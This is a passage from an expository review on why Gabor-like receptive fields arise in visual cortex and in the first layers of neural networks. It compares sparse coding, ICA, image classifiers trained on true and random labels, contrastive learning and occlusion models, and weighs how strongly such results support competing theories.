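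On this account, V1 has edge detectors because objects move, come closer and tilt, and the filters must respond consistently to these changes. The filters' shapes do not depend on sparseness, independence, slowness or the animal's experience. However, the argument yields a family of filters and does not by itself determine how many of each size, elongation and orientation a cortex should contain. Models that learn from photographs do predict this distribution, and recordings from V1 can test their predictions.

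## First layers of image classifiers, including those trained on random labels

Sparse coding, ICA and slow feature analysis each specify a goal for the code itself. Researchers train image classifiers only to name what a photograph shows, but the first layer usually learns Gabor-like filters too.

Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks, whose first layer is a set of small filters, typically between 3 by 3 and 11 by 11 pixels, with separate weights for red, green and blue. The network applies every filter at every position in the image, usually sets negative outputs to zero, and passes the results to the next layer. Only the first layer's weights multiply pixels directly, so one can draw them as images and compare them with the maps of simple cells. Training starts from random weights. After each batch of labelled photographs, gradient descent changes every weight in the network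 slightly to reduce the classification error.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a deep convolutional network to recognize objects. Many of its first-layer filters were Gabor-like, although nothing in the training referred to edges, sparseness or neurons. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, described Gabor filters and blobs of colour as a common result of training deep networks on natural images. These first-layer features did not seem specific to one dataset or task.

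*What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2023) reports results that count against another coding theory, which holds that V1 has edge detectors because recognizing objects requires them.

### The energy profile

Two networks may learn equivalent sets of filters even if no filter in one matches a filter in the other, so Chowers and Weiss compared whole sets. They took the principal components of the training patches, $\mathbf{u}_1, \mathbf{u}_2, \dots$, and for a set of $K$ filters calculated

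$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)^2$$

The product $\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{u}_i$ is the output of filter $k$ when the input is component $i$, so $e_i$ measures how strongly the set of filters typically responds to that component. The energy profile is the list of the $e_i$. Because the principal components of photographs are roughly waves, the profile shows how sensitive the layer is to each spatial frequency.

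Chowers and Weiss trained two standard network designs, VGG11 and ResNet18, on small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on photographs of faces (CelebA). They then correlated the networks' energy profiles with one another. All the networks are VGG11 except in the third row.

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starting weights | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
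| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Trained weights and initial weights | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

The random initial filters respond about equally to all components. After training, the layer responds most to intermediate frequencies and only weakly to very low and very high ones. Filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours have little room for stripes and give profiles with only 27 entries. But networks with 7-by-7 filters, trained on the larger ImageNet photographs, also had very similar profiles.

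### Frozen filters and random labels

A preference for intermediate frequencies would make sense for recognizing objects. High frequencies in photographs are often noisy, and low ones depend heavily on the lighting. Human vision is also most sensitive to intermediate frequencies. If recognition needed this preference, a network without it should do worse.

Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random initial weights and trained only the later layers. On CIFAR-10, deep versions of VGG trained this way reached almost the same loss and accuracy as fully trained ones, on both the training images and new images. The later layers compensated for the random filters, which was possible because the 64 weighted sums those filters compute completely determine the 27 input numbers in each patch.

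In another test, they gave every training image a random label. A large network can memorize such labels, but there are no categories to discover, and no particular frequencies should help. The profiles were still close to those learned from true labels (see the table) and almost uncorrelated with the initial weights.

The task therefore does not require the consistent profile. The classification error still matters in one respect, because its gradient updates the weights.

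### A formula for the profile

Chowers and Weiss traced the profile to gradient descent by analysing a simpler network trained to minimize squared error. It has one layer of filters and no nonlinearity, and its output is the sum of the filters' outputs, averaged over the image.

In this network, learning separates into one equation for each principal component. Let $\lambda_i^2$ be the variance of component $i$ across the training patches, $\eta$ the step size, and $b_i$ the covariance of the component with the label. Apart from constants, the average filter's weight on the component, $a_i$, changes at each step according to

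$$a_i(t) = a_i(t-1) + \eta\,\big[b_i - \lambda_i^2\,a_i(t-1)\big]$$

If it starts at zero, after $t$ steps it is

$$a_i(t) = b_i\,\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i^2}$$

With random labels, $b_i$ would be zero in an infinite dataset. In a finite one, chance leaves a small covariance, whose typical size is proportional to $\lambda_i$ because components that vary more produce larger accidents. True labels behave in nearly the same way. Chowers and Weiss measured the correlations between labels and patch components in CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet and found them all close to zero, since a few pixels reveal very little about which object a photograph shows. Replacing $b_i$ with $\lambda_i$ gives the energy profile, up to a constant and a small contribution from the initial weights:

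$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

For example, suppose the step size is 0.1 and the low, middle and high frequency components have variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. After 100 steps, the sensitivity to the middle one is $(1-0.99^{100})/\sqrt{0.1} = 0.634/0.316$, or about 2.0.

| Steps | Low frequency (variance 1) | Middle frequency (variance 0.1) | High frequency (variance 0.01) |
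|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Limit | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |

Components with a large variance are learned quickly and stop growing at $1/\lambda_i$, while those with a small variance are still growing, in proportion to $\lambda_i$. The peak lies between the two groups, at a variance of roughly $1.3/(\eta t)$, which is 0.13 after 100 steps. The peak at middle frequencies depends on the variances of the patches and on when training stops, not on the labels.

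In the limit of long training, the network whitens its input, meaning that its sensitivity to each component is inversely proportional to that component's standard deviation. A network trained for a limited time whitens only the components with large variance. Classifiers thus partly learn the transform that researchers apply as preprocessing for sparse coding or ICA.

The formula fits real, nonlinear networks well. Chowers and Weiss kept the step size constant and chose the number of steps that gave the best match. The correlation with the learned profiles was 0.90 on ImageNet, 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA, against about 0.1 for random initial weights. Fitting one number gives the formula some freedom, because it moves the peak, so their experiments with altered data are stronger evidence:

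- They relabelled the CIFAR-10 images according to how much energy each had in a chosen component, so that the labels did depend on the patches. For the 15th component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to around zero.
- They amplified one component in every patch and left the labels alone. The formula still matched the learned profile once they changed that component's variance to the new value.

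They also checked directly for whitening. In the original images, the correlation between points 10 pixels apart was above 0.5, and random filters left it almost unchanged. Learned filters reduced it to about 0.2, whereas perfect whitening would have reduced it to zero.

The proof is less secure than these experiments. It assumes that the size of each chance covariance converges to its average as the dataset grows. But the average and the spread around it shrink at the same rate, so the spread remains about three quarters of the average. The formula therefore gives the linear network's typical profile, and a single run with one output could differ from it considerably.

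### Why random labels leave a trace of the images

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, had already used a symmetry argument to show that the first layer takes on some of the structure of the images. If the inputs are Gaussian, reversing the sign of component $i$ in all of them leaves their distribution unchanged. The labels are still random, and the initial weights have no preferred direction. Training is therefore just as likely to produce a given filter as the same filter with component $i$ reversed. For any two different components $i$ and $j$, the average of $(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}_j)$ over trained filters then equals its own negative, so it is zero.

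The weights therefore have the same principal components as the images, whatever the architecture, learning rate or number of classes. The argument does not determine how much the weights vary along each component. In experiments on CIFAR-10, with both random and real labels, the weights' variance along a component tended to rise and then fall as the images' variance along it increased. The later formula has the same shape.

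Maennel and colleagues found that networks first trained on random labels often learned a new set of images faster, even with their weights rescaled to their original size. In a small network, replacing the learned first-layer filters with random draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance gave almost the whole benefit. These draws reproduce how strongly the filters respond to each frequency, but they don't line up the waves to make an edge. The first layer's benefit therefore came mostly from the second-order statistics of its filters, not from their individual shapes.

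Maennel and colleagues pooled the first-layer filters of 70 networks trained with random labels. They could see a match with the images' principal components in the covariance of the pooled filters, but it was not obvious in individual filters.

### What the energy profile leaves out

Rotating the set of filters doesn't change the energy profile. Suppose two filters respond to a component with strengths of 3 and 1. If we replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, the new strengths are about 2.8 and 1.4, but the squares still add up to 10. The same holds for every component, although the new filters may look nothing like the old ones.

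The principal components, symmetric whitening filters and ICA filters that Bell and Sejnowski compared all have a profile proportional to $1/\lambda_i$ when scaled to whiten the patches. A theory of the profile can explain which frequencies a first layer prefers, but not why its filters are oriented or localized.

According to the proof by Chowers and Weiss, every filter in the linear network receives the same change at each step, so all the filters learn the same pattern and differ only in their initial weights. With random labels, the covariances $b_i$ have random signs, and the pattern would look like filtered noise.

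In the networks that Ingrosso and Goldt trained on sharp-edged artificial images, localization depended on more than pairwise correlations. They followed it through training with the inverse participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{IPR}(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

which is 1 if one pixel has all the weight and 0.01 if 100 pixels share it equally. Early in training, the test error followed a theory that treats the inputs as Gaussian. The theory began to fail just when the ratio rose, so these networks seem to learn pairwise correlations first and higher-order structure later.

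For a single neuron, Ingrosso and Goldt split the weight change into a part that depends on pairwise correlations and a part that depends on fourth-order statistics that would be zero for Gaussian inputs. With both parts, the weights became more localized as the edges in the images sharpened, but with the first part alone, they did not localize however sharp the images were. The localization did not come from the small window of a convolutional filter, because the original network had no such windows. A convolutional network trained on one-dimensional versions of the task learned similar filters whether its windows were 9 or 59 pixels long.

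Lufkin and colleagues explain the process as a kind of competition in which weights that are already large in some neighbourhood grow faster than the rest. In 26 of 28 runs, their equations predicted where a neuron's field would peak. Neither account explains orientation, though Lufkin and colleagues suggest that noise may be important, because an earlier model by Karklin and Simoncelli linked it to orientation selectivity.

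### Waves in untrained networks

Some properties that look learned come from the architecture. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011), in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, asked why networks with random filters sometimes classify images almost as well as trained ones. They studied a unit that applies one filter at every position in its input, squares the outputs and adds them. If the filter wraps around at the borders, the unit's response is

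$$p(x) \propto \sum_{\omega} \lvert F(\omega)\rvert^2\,\lvert X(\omega)\rvert^2$$

where $F$ and $X$ are the Fourier transforms of the filter and the input. For an input of fixed total power, the best choice is to put all of it into the frequency where the filter is strongest. The optimal stimulus is therefore a wave, even if the filter is random. Its phase does not appear in the formula, so shifting the wave makes no difference. Without wrapping, some wave is still close to optimal, and the shortfall shrinks as the input gets larger relative to the filter.

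An experimenter who measured such a unit would usually find a preferred orientation, a preferred frequency and tolerance of small shifts, which are all properties of a complex cell. Berkes and Wiskott also characterized their slow units by optimal stimuli. One has to measure untrained units of the same design to know how much of such a result comes from learning.

Learning still improved classification. On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the best architecture reached 59.5% accuracy with trained weights and 53.2% with random ones. But many trained networks did worse than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes. On NORB, the photographs of toys, 48 random filters gave 95.2% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for k-means. Saxe and his co-authors recommended reporting the performance of random weights, to separate the effect of the architecture from that of learning.

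### Waves from contrastive learning

Many current image models learn without labels, through contrastive learning. The training alters each image, for example by cropping or blurring it, and rewards the network for giving both versions similar outputs and different images dissimilar ones. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, worked out the best possible outputs for shifts that wrap around, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all frequencies above a limit. One optimal set of outputs is

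$$y_i = \frac{\lvert X(k_i)\rvert^2}{g(k_i)}$$

rescaled to a total length of 1, where $g(k_i)$ is the average power at frequency $k_i$ over the dataset. Shifting an image changes only its phases, brightness affects only the zero frequency, rescaling cancels contrast, and the blur leaves the chosen frequencies alone. Dividing by the average power gives every output the same variance, which is again partial whitening. The result holds for any images whose statistics are the same at every position, including white noise.

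Torralba and Weiss trained small convolutional networks on three sets of photographs and six sets of artificial images made of noise or overlapping shapes. When the two versions of an image were shifted crops, the filters became waves for every dataset. These networks average over the whole image, and those that also square the filter outputs lose nearly all information about how the waves line up to form edges. But networks that set negative outputs to zero instead of squaring also learned waves.

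The filters became much more localized when the alterations included crops of varying size and shape, mirror images and nonlinear colour changes. Torralba and Weiss presume that localized filters keep the outputs more stable under these alterations. They may do so because enlarging an image changes its frequencies, and a small filter responds to a wider band of them.

The photographs were the same in both cases, so non-Gaussian images alone do not guarantee localized filters. The architecture and training task determine whether a network uses the higher-order structure in the images.

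### How universal the filters are

Networks trained on similar images receive pixels with the same covariance. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) presents a theorem giving conditions under which independently trained networks end up with nearly the same dominant subspace of weights in each layer. The first layer is the simplest case because its input covariance is identical across networks. Deeper layers need an extra assumption, since their inputs depend on what earlier layers have learned. The theorem does not imply that real networks meet these conditions.

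Measurements in later layers show a similar regularity. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, computed the principal components of the spatial filters in VGG networks. From the second layer onward, they found the same few patterns for filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and for three datasets. Networks trained on random labels learned slightly distorted versions of these patterns. The first layer had a different set of patterns. When they fixed the spatial filters to the common patterns and trained only the weights that combine channels, the network recovered most of its performance.

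Babaiee and colleagues propose that a universal set of "master key filters" exists. Their evidence comes from networks in which each spatial filter processes a single channel and a separate step mixes the channels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes how they reduced the set to eight. They compressed each trained 7-by-7 filter to a single number, generated candidate filters by varying that number, and searched for a small set that could replace the filters of a trained network. The paper relates the eight filters to the idealized receptive fields of scale-space theory, which derives Gaussian derivatives from symmetry.

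Networks with similar first layers do not necessarily match V1. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, compared small networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 images. A network scores higher when pairs of images that produce different patterns of activity in V1 also produce different first-layer outputs. On enlarged images, an untrained network scored 0.053 and one trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.022. At the resolution used in training, the two scored about the same.

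Leutenegger has since reported that the untrained network's lead depends on the analysis. In a related set of models, standardizing each unit's outputs turned a lead of 0.030 into a deficit of 0.011. The scores are also low enough that a single number, the brightness of each image, scored 0.054, as high as the untrained network.

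## What a Gabor-like filter shows about a theory, and which tests show more

Sparse coding, ICA, k-means, temporal coherence and ordinary image classifiers all learn Gabor-like filters from photographs, so each could explain why V1 has neurons with such receptive fields. The more likely a theory's rivals are to give the same result, the less the result supports that theory, and the exact amount of support can be calculated with Bayes' theorem.

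### The inference in likelihood ratios

Let $G$ be the observation that simple cells have Gabor-like receptive fields, $T$ a theory about the goal of V1, and $R$ a rival theory. Then

$$\frac{P(T\mid G)}{P(R\mid G)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(G\mid T)}{P(G\mid R)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the theory is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Simulations bear only on this factor. When a sparse coding model learns Gabor-like filters, the result shows that $P(G\mid T)$ is high, so a cortex optimized for sparse coding would probably have the receptive fields that Hubel and Wiesel found. The simulation adds no new data about the cortex itself.

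Suppose that this probability is 0.95 for sparse coding, and that sparse coding and its rival start with even odds.

| Probability of Gabor-like fields under the rival | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sparse coding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |

In 1996 the obvious rival to sparse coding was principal components analysis, which gives waves that fill the patch. The ratio is large against that rival, so it was reasonable to see Olshausen and Field's result as strong support for sparse coding. When the rival is ICA or temporal coherence, the bottom row is more accurate.

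Nobody has measured these probabilities. A theory such as "V1 seeks a sparse code" leaves open the penalty, the number of units and the preprocessing, so one can think of $P(G\mid T)$ as the share of reasonable choices for these details that produce Gabor-like filters. Brito and Gerstner expect about half of all possible learning nonlinearities to find heavy-tailed features, which gives a rough figure for a nonlinearity picked at random, without any theory. Compared with that, sparse coding would have a ratio of about 1.9.

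Modellers also know in advance what they want to find. If a first attempt gives waves or blobs, they can change the whitening or the number of units and try again, and they may never publish the failure. Saxe and colleagues openly chose the settings that best fitted the recordings. This freedom makes a match more likely under every theory, true or false, which pushes the ratio towards 1.

Failing to learn Gabor-like filters does exclude some theories, such as linear slow feature analysis. But whether a theory fails also depends on its assumptions about the input. For example, principal components analysis fails on plain image patches but not on windowed ones.

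Further measurements support a theory only if rival theories predict them less well. Ten independent measurements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would together raise a theory's probability from 50% to about 64%, while a single measurement with a ratio of 5 would raise it to 83%. The length, bandwidth and orientation tuning of the filters are more like the ten weak measurements, and they are not even independent.

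### A sufficient goal and the actual goal

Olshausen and Field showed that sparseness, combined with preserving information, is sufficient to produce Gabor-like filters. Showing that this is V1's actual goal would also require evidence that V1 does not get its receptive fields in some other way. Similarly, someone who leaves the office at five every day could be catching a train, or their shift could end at five. Watching them leave at five for another year would not distinguish between these explanations, but checking whether they walk to the station might.

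Even if we knew what quantity the cortex optimizes, we might not know why. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, point out that one criterion can serve several goals. Reducing redundancy, for example, can help to send more information through a limited channel, learn the statistics of the input, or recognize patterns. Compression is unlikely to be the goal in V1, because V1 has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. Barlow later used the term "redundancy exploitation" so that people would not mistake his idea for compression.

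### The argument from convergence

A defender of these theories can argue that the agreement among methods counts in their favor. Every model is unrealistic in some way. Most have no spikes, many use learning rules that a neuron could not compute from its own connections, and nearly all whiten their input more completely than the retina does. If the filters depended on one of these details, the match with V1 would probably be a coincidence. The filters still appear when the details change, so it is more credible that they would also appear in a real cortex, whose details nobody knows exactly.

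Agreement can also point to a principle that the methods share. Brito and Gerstner found one at the level of the learning rule, and others have proposed more general ones. *Brain-like variational inference* (2025) derives both sparse coding and predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its input and corrects itself by the errors, from a single objective called free energy. In linear predictive coding, this is

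$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mathbf{x}-\Phi\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0\rVert^2$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the neural activity, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ is the activity expected in advance, and $\Phi$ is the dictionary. The second term comes from assuming that the activities have a Gaussian distribution. Assuming a heavy-tailed distribution instead turns it into a sparseness penalty, and the result is sparse coding.

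The common objective does not guarantee common filters, however. Set $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ to zero and choose the best activity for each patch. The average of $F$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(I+\Phi\Phi^T)^{-1}C\big]$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the patches. Only pairwise correlations appear in it. On whitened patches $C$ is the identity, every rotation of the dictionary does equally well, and the model has no reason to prefer edges. The sparseness penalty, which is the part the two theories do not share, is what selects the Gabor-like filters.

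*Optimal feature encoding in early vision* (2025) describes an even broader principle, that limited resources and the statistics of the environment lead the brain to compute efficiently. The paper's model selects features such as edges by lossy compression, without regard to how accurately the image could be reconstructed. It discards the most common patches, those of uniform brightness, because they would take up most of its limited output. Sparse coding and ICA, by contrast, aim for nearly lossless coding. Because the principle is broad enough to cover both approaches, it is probably true of the visual system, but we can learn little from it about what V1 does.

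The best case for convergence comes from comparing the senses. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the primary sensory areas of the cortex all use qualitatively the same learning algorithm. Saxe and colleagues took up this idea because reviews of experiments had found that these areas change in surprisingly similar ways after unusual experience. Besides the simulated goggles, they imitated an experiment in which rats grew up hearing the same pulsed tone repeatedly and later had more auditory neurons than usual tuned to its frequency. All five algorithms, trained on natural sounds and speech with a 4 kHz tone added, also learned more filters than usual at that frequency. Mountcastle proposed a shared kind of algorithm without specifying which one, so agreement among the five supports his idea.

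When several theories predict Gabor-like filters, finding such filters gives almost no reason to prefer one of those theories over another. Suppose that ten theories each start with a probability of 10%, and that five of them produce Gabor-like filters with probability 0.9 and the other five with probability 0.05. Observing Gabor-like filters raises the combined probability of the first five from 50% to about 95%. Each of those five rises only from 10% to about 19%, and they remain equally probable.

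Agreement is also weaker evidence when the methods are not independent. The five algorithms all favor sparse representations and use the same whitening step and training photographs, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Some non-sparse methods, such as slow feature analysis, also learn Gabor-like filters.

Work on altered visual experience shows how easily evidence for a family of theories can be mistaken for evidence for one member. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) argue that the changes in animals raised with abnormal visual input are the strongest evidence that experience matters in visual development. Most accounts of sparse coding had dealt only with normal input, so they tested three sparse coding models on abnormal input. The models' success supports sparse coding, because they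 could have failed. It would favour sparse coding over ICA or k-means only if those methods did worse, and they did not in the simulations of goggle-rearing.

### Sparse features in computer vision

In the 2000s, many engineers were encouraged by the likeness to V1 and began to describe images by sparse codes before classifying them. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014), in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification*, write that the physiological evidence for sparse representations was still in dispute, but that the similarity between the learned filters and V1 receptive fields "has played a major role in their widespread acceptance". They asked whether sparseness helps a computer classify images.

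Their design separates sparseness during learning from sparseness during use. They learned filters $\mathbf{f}_j$ from whole images $\mathbf{x}_i$ by minimizing

$$\sum_i\Big\lVert\mathbf{x}_i-\sum_j\mathbf{f}_j*\mathbf{t}_{ij}\Big\rVert^2+\lambda_{\text{learn}}\sum_{i,j}\lVert\mathbf{t}_{ij}\rVert_1$$

The star stands for convolution, which applies a filter at every position, and $\mathbf{t}_{ij}$ is a map of how strongly filter $j$ is active at each point of image $i$. This is Olshausen and Field's objective with whole images in place of patches. Once the filters are fixed, one can describe a new image by solving the same problem for the maps alone, with a separate penalty $\lambda_{\text{extract}}$. This gives a sparse description but takes a lot of computing time. Alternatively, one can convolve the image with each filter and use the output as it is.

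Either way, the system then separated positive from negative values, smoothed and shrank the maps, reduced the number of dimensions, and passed the result to a standard classifier. Rigamonti and colleagues ran it with learned filters, random filters and a well-known handcrafted set made mostly of Gaussian derivatives. They mainly used greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs and checked the result on Caltech-101, which has 101 object categories.

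Plain convolution classified images as well as the sparse description did, whichever filters they used. Raising $\lambda_{\text{extract}}$ eventually made accuracy drop sharply. To look for conditions in which sparseness might help, they added noise to the CIFAR-10 images, either random variation in every pixel or random lines drawn across the picture. These are the accuracies with learned filters:

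| Added noise | Plain convolution | Best sparse setting | Sparsest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pixel noise | 69.4% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Strong pixel noise | 60.3% | 63.5% | 59.9% |
| One line | 48.5% | 47.0% | 31.8% |
| One to three lines | 35.2% | 33.5% | 15.1% |

Sparse descriptions performed best only under strong pixel noise. The reconstruction term in the objective is equivalent to assuming this kind of noise, so the code leaves out much of the noise. Lines match edge filters well, so the sparse code used its few active coefficients to represent them.

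In an earlier round of these experiments, Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (*Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, 2011) computed sparse descriptions of images with two algorithms, gradient descent and matching pursuit. At the same sparseness, the two reconstructed the images about equally well, but the descriptions from matching pursuit gave much worse classification. Olshausen and Field's objective includes only reconstruction error and sparseness, so a code can score well on it and still be poor for recognition.

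The later paper also explains why others had found a benefit. In a rival system that cuts images into overlapping patches, setting small outputs to zero raised accuracy on colour images from 75.8% to 78.2%. This helped because overlapping patches describe the same pixels many times, and removing small outputs reduces that redundancy. The benefit disappeared with greyscale patches that did not overlap.

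Filters learned with the sparseness penalty outperformed random and handcrafted ones, even when the system applied them by plain convolution. The handcrafted filters came close when the images were whitened, but without whitening they lost more than ten percentage points and fell below random filters with whitening. Rigamonti and colleagues did not test filters learned in another way, such as by k-means, so the advantage may come from learning from images in general rather than from sparseness. The results show that resemblance to V1 was a poor guide to what a classifier needs. They do not rule out a sparse code in V1, which a brain might use to save energy.

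### How much orientation selectivity improves a code

If V1 has oriented receptive fields because they reduce redundancy, then oriented filters should reduce it considerably more than unoriented ones. ICA finds the filters that reduce redundancy most, even if they are only slightly better than the alternatives. Eichhorn and colleagues measured how large the advantage of oriented filters is.

The baseline was random whitening, which whitens the patches and then rotates them by a random amount. The resulting filters have no regular structure. ICA differs only in using the best rotation, so the difference between the two methods' scores is the most that the shape of the filters can contribute. The data were about 40,000 patches of 7 by 7 pixels from photographs taken around Bristol, in colour and in grey, and all scores came from patches not used in training. ICA is supposed to minimize the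 mutual information among the outputs, and the table gives the reduction in bits per output.

| Step | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| From pixels to random whitening | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Further gain from principal components | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Further gain from ICA | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| ICA's further gain as a share of its total reduction | 3.20% | 2.39% |

Removing pairwise correlations achieves nearly everything, and any whitening filters will do that. The share stayed at about 3% for larger patches.

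Previous estimates were much higher. One group reported an advantage of more than 100% for ICA on colour images, but Eichhorn and colleagues, using the same images, could not reproduce the result or explain the difference. Another study found that learned filters improved on traditional ones by 15 to 20%, but its images had already been bandpass filtered. This filtering removes many of the pairwise correlations, which makes the remaining gain from ICA look larger by comparison.

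To test how well ICA's assumptions describe the patches, they then fitted a comparison model in which the probability of a whitened patch depends only on its overall contrast, meaning the length of the vector of whitened values. Rotating the vector doesn't change its length, so the shape of the filters doesn't matter in this model. Although it has only two adjustable parameters and ICA on the colour patches has more than 10,000, the simpler model fitted new patches better. Its improvement over random whitening was almost twice that of ICA for colour patches and more than three times that of ICA for grey ones.

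Image patches differ greatly in contrast. A patch of sky gives small outputs in every filter and a patch of branches gives large ones, so even the outputs of random filters had a heavy-tailed, roughly Laplacian distribution. ICA's outputs had heavier tails, which is why it finds edges, but the difference was modest. If the ICA outputs were independent, mixing many of them at random would give something close to a Gaussian. Eichhorn and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling each ICA output separately across the patches, which destroys any dependence among the outputs, and then computing the random filters' outputs from the shuffled data. The resulting distributions were nearly Gaussian, unlike the real ones, so the components that ICA finds in photographs are not independent.

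In a further test they rounded the outputs to a limited precision and measured how accurately the patch could be rebuilt. Principal components needed up to 1 bit per output less than ICA for the same squared error. Rounding divides the space of possible patches into small boxes, and a box of a given volume keeps its contents closest to the centre when it is a cube. Unscaled principal components give cubes because they are at right angles to one another, while the ICA filters are not and give slanted boxes. By this measure the principal components make the better code, although they are waves that look nothing like receptive fields in V1.

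Although ICA reproduces the filters, these numbers are evidence against linear redundancy reduction as the reason for orientation selectivity. The evidence has limits. A small share of the total redundancy may still matter a great deal, because edges and textures depend on higher-order correlations. Eichhorn and colleagues considered this objection but found no measure by which the improvement looked large. To the eye, artificial patches drawn from the ICA model resembled natural ones no more than those from random whitening did. Squared error on pixels may also have little to do with what an animal needs to see. Finally, all the codes were linear, with no more outputs than inputs, and the researchers expected any advantage of orientation selectivity to appear in nonlinear models.

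### Occlusion and round receptive fields

Some models that produce Gabor-like filters differ in what else they produce. Bornschein and colleagues compared two that differ only in how they combine image components. In the linear model, each pixel is the sum of the active components. In the occlusive model, each pixel takes the value of the active component with the largest magnitude there. If two components have values of 3 and −5 at some pixel, the linear model gives −2 and the occlusive model gives −5. The occlusive rule roughly imitates one object hiding another, but it doesn't represent which object is nearer.

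In both models, a component is either present in a patch or absent. Both estimate from the photographs how many components a typical patch contains and how noisy it is, so the researchers did not choose the sparseness by hand. They passed the patches, rather than whitening them, through filters like those of the cells that send signals to the cortex.

The occlusive model used four or five components for an average patch, and the linear model used seven or eight. A more useful difference for comparison with the cortex was the share of "globular" fields, which are round, with a centre of one sign and a surround of the other. Both models learned some, but the occlusive model learned far more in every experiment. Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice all contain substantial shares of globular fields, somewhat below those of the occlusive model and well above those of standard sparse coding.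 In other respects, including the detailed shapes of the Gabor-like fields, the two models were too similar to show clearly which fits the cortex better.

Bornschein and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models combine crossed Gabor filters. Adding two crossed filters and scaling down the result gives something close to a blob, so a linear model with adjustable coefficients can build blobs without learning them separately. If each pixel instead takes its value from the strongest component there, no combination of Gabor filters gives a blob, and the model has to learn blobs as separate components. It uses them for corners and the ends of branches.

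The share of globular fields is a better test than the Gabor shape, because standard sparse coding makes many globular fields improbable and the occlusive model makes them probable. But it is not decisive. Changing the preprocessing to whitening reduced the occlusive model's share, though it stayed well above the linear model's. Restricting components to being present or absent also matters, because the linear model with that restriction had more globular fields than standard sparse coding did. Loxley notes that Rehn and Sommer in 2007 and Olshausen in 2013 obtained more varied receptive fields from sparse coding models without occlusion. Bornschein and colleagues reply that the linear models with many globular fields had their sparseness set by hand, in one case to match the recordings.

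The measured shares are also uncertain. Experimenters who use bars and gratings to search for cells tend to miss those with no preferred orientation, which is probably why early studies seldom reported them. The occlusive model was also more realistic in one respect but reconstructed images less accurately. Its reconstruction errors on four example patches were between 0.42 and 0.63, compared with about 0.1 for standard sparse coding, which used many more active components.

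Bornschein and colleagues propose an experiment that would avoid comparing receptive field shapes. Researchers would record from several simple cells with receptive fields at the same location while showing two edges, first separately and then crossing. Responses to the crossing should differ more from responses to the single edges under the linear model than under the occlusive model, because the linear model combines less specific components and can add and subtract them freely.

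### Tests on responses, wiring and sparseness

Recordings allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can check a model's predictions against a neuron's responses to new images. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* used dictionaries from a convolutional form of sparse coding as the fixed first layer of networks that predict the responses of macaque V1 neurons. The networks predicted as well as any at the time and needed less data, and the improvement was larger for neurons that respond to complex patterns. The paper takes this as support for sparse coding. It is at least evidence that sparse dictionaries suit these neurons better than filters learned from scratch on limited recordings. Ranking sparse coding above its rivals would require showing that dictionaries from ICA or k-means predict less accurately when used as the same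 fixed layer.

Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, made a comparison of this type, with a measurement that modellers had rarely tried to match. They trained one recurrent network, in which the units also send signals to each other, on films of natural scenes with four different goals:

- predicting the frame 40 milliseconds ahead
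- recovering the current frame from a noisy version
- filling in missing parts of the current frame
- reproducing the current frame with as little activity as possible, as in a sparse autoencoder

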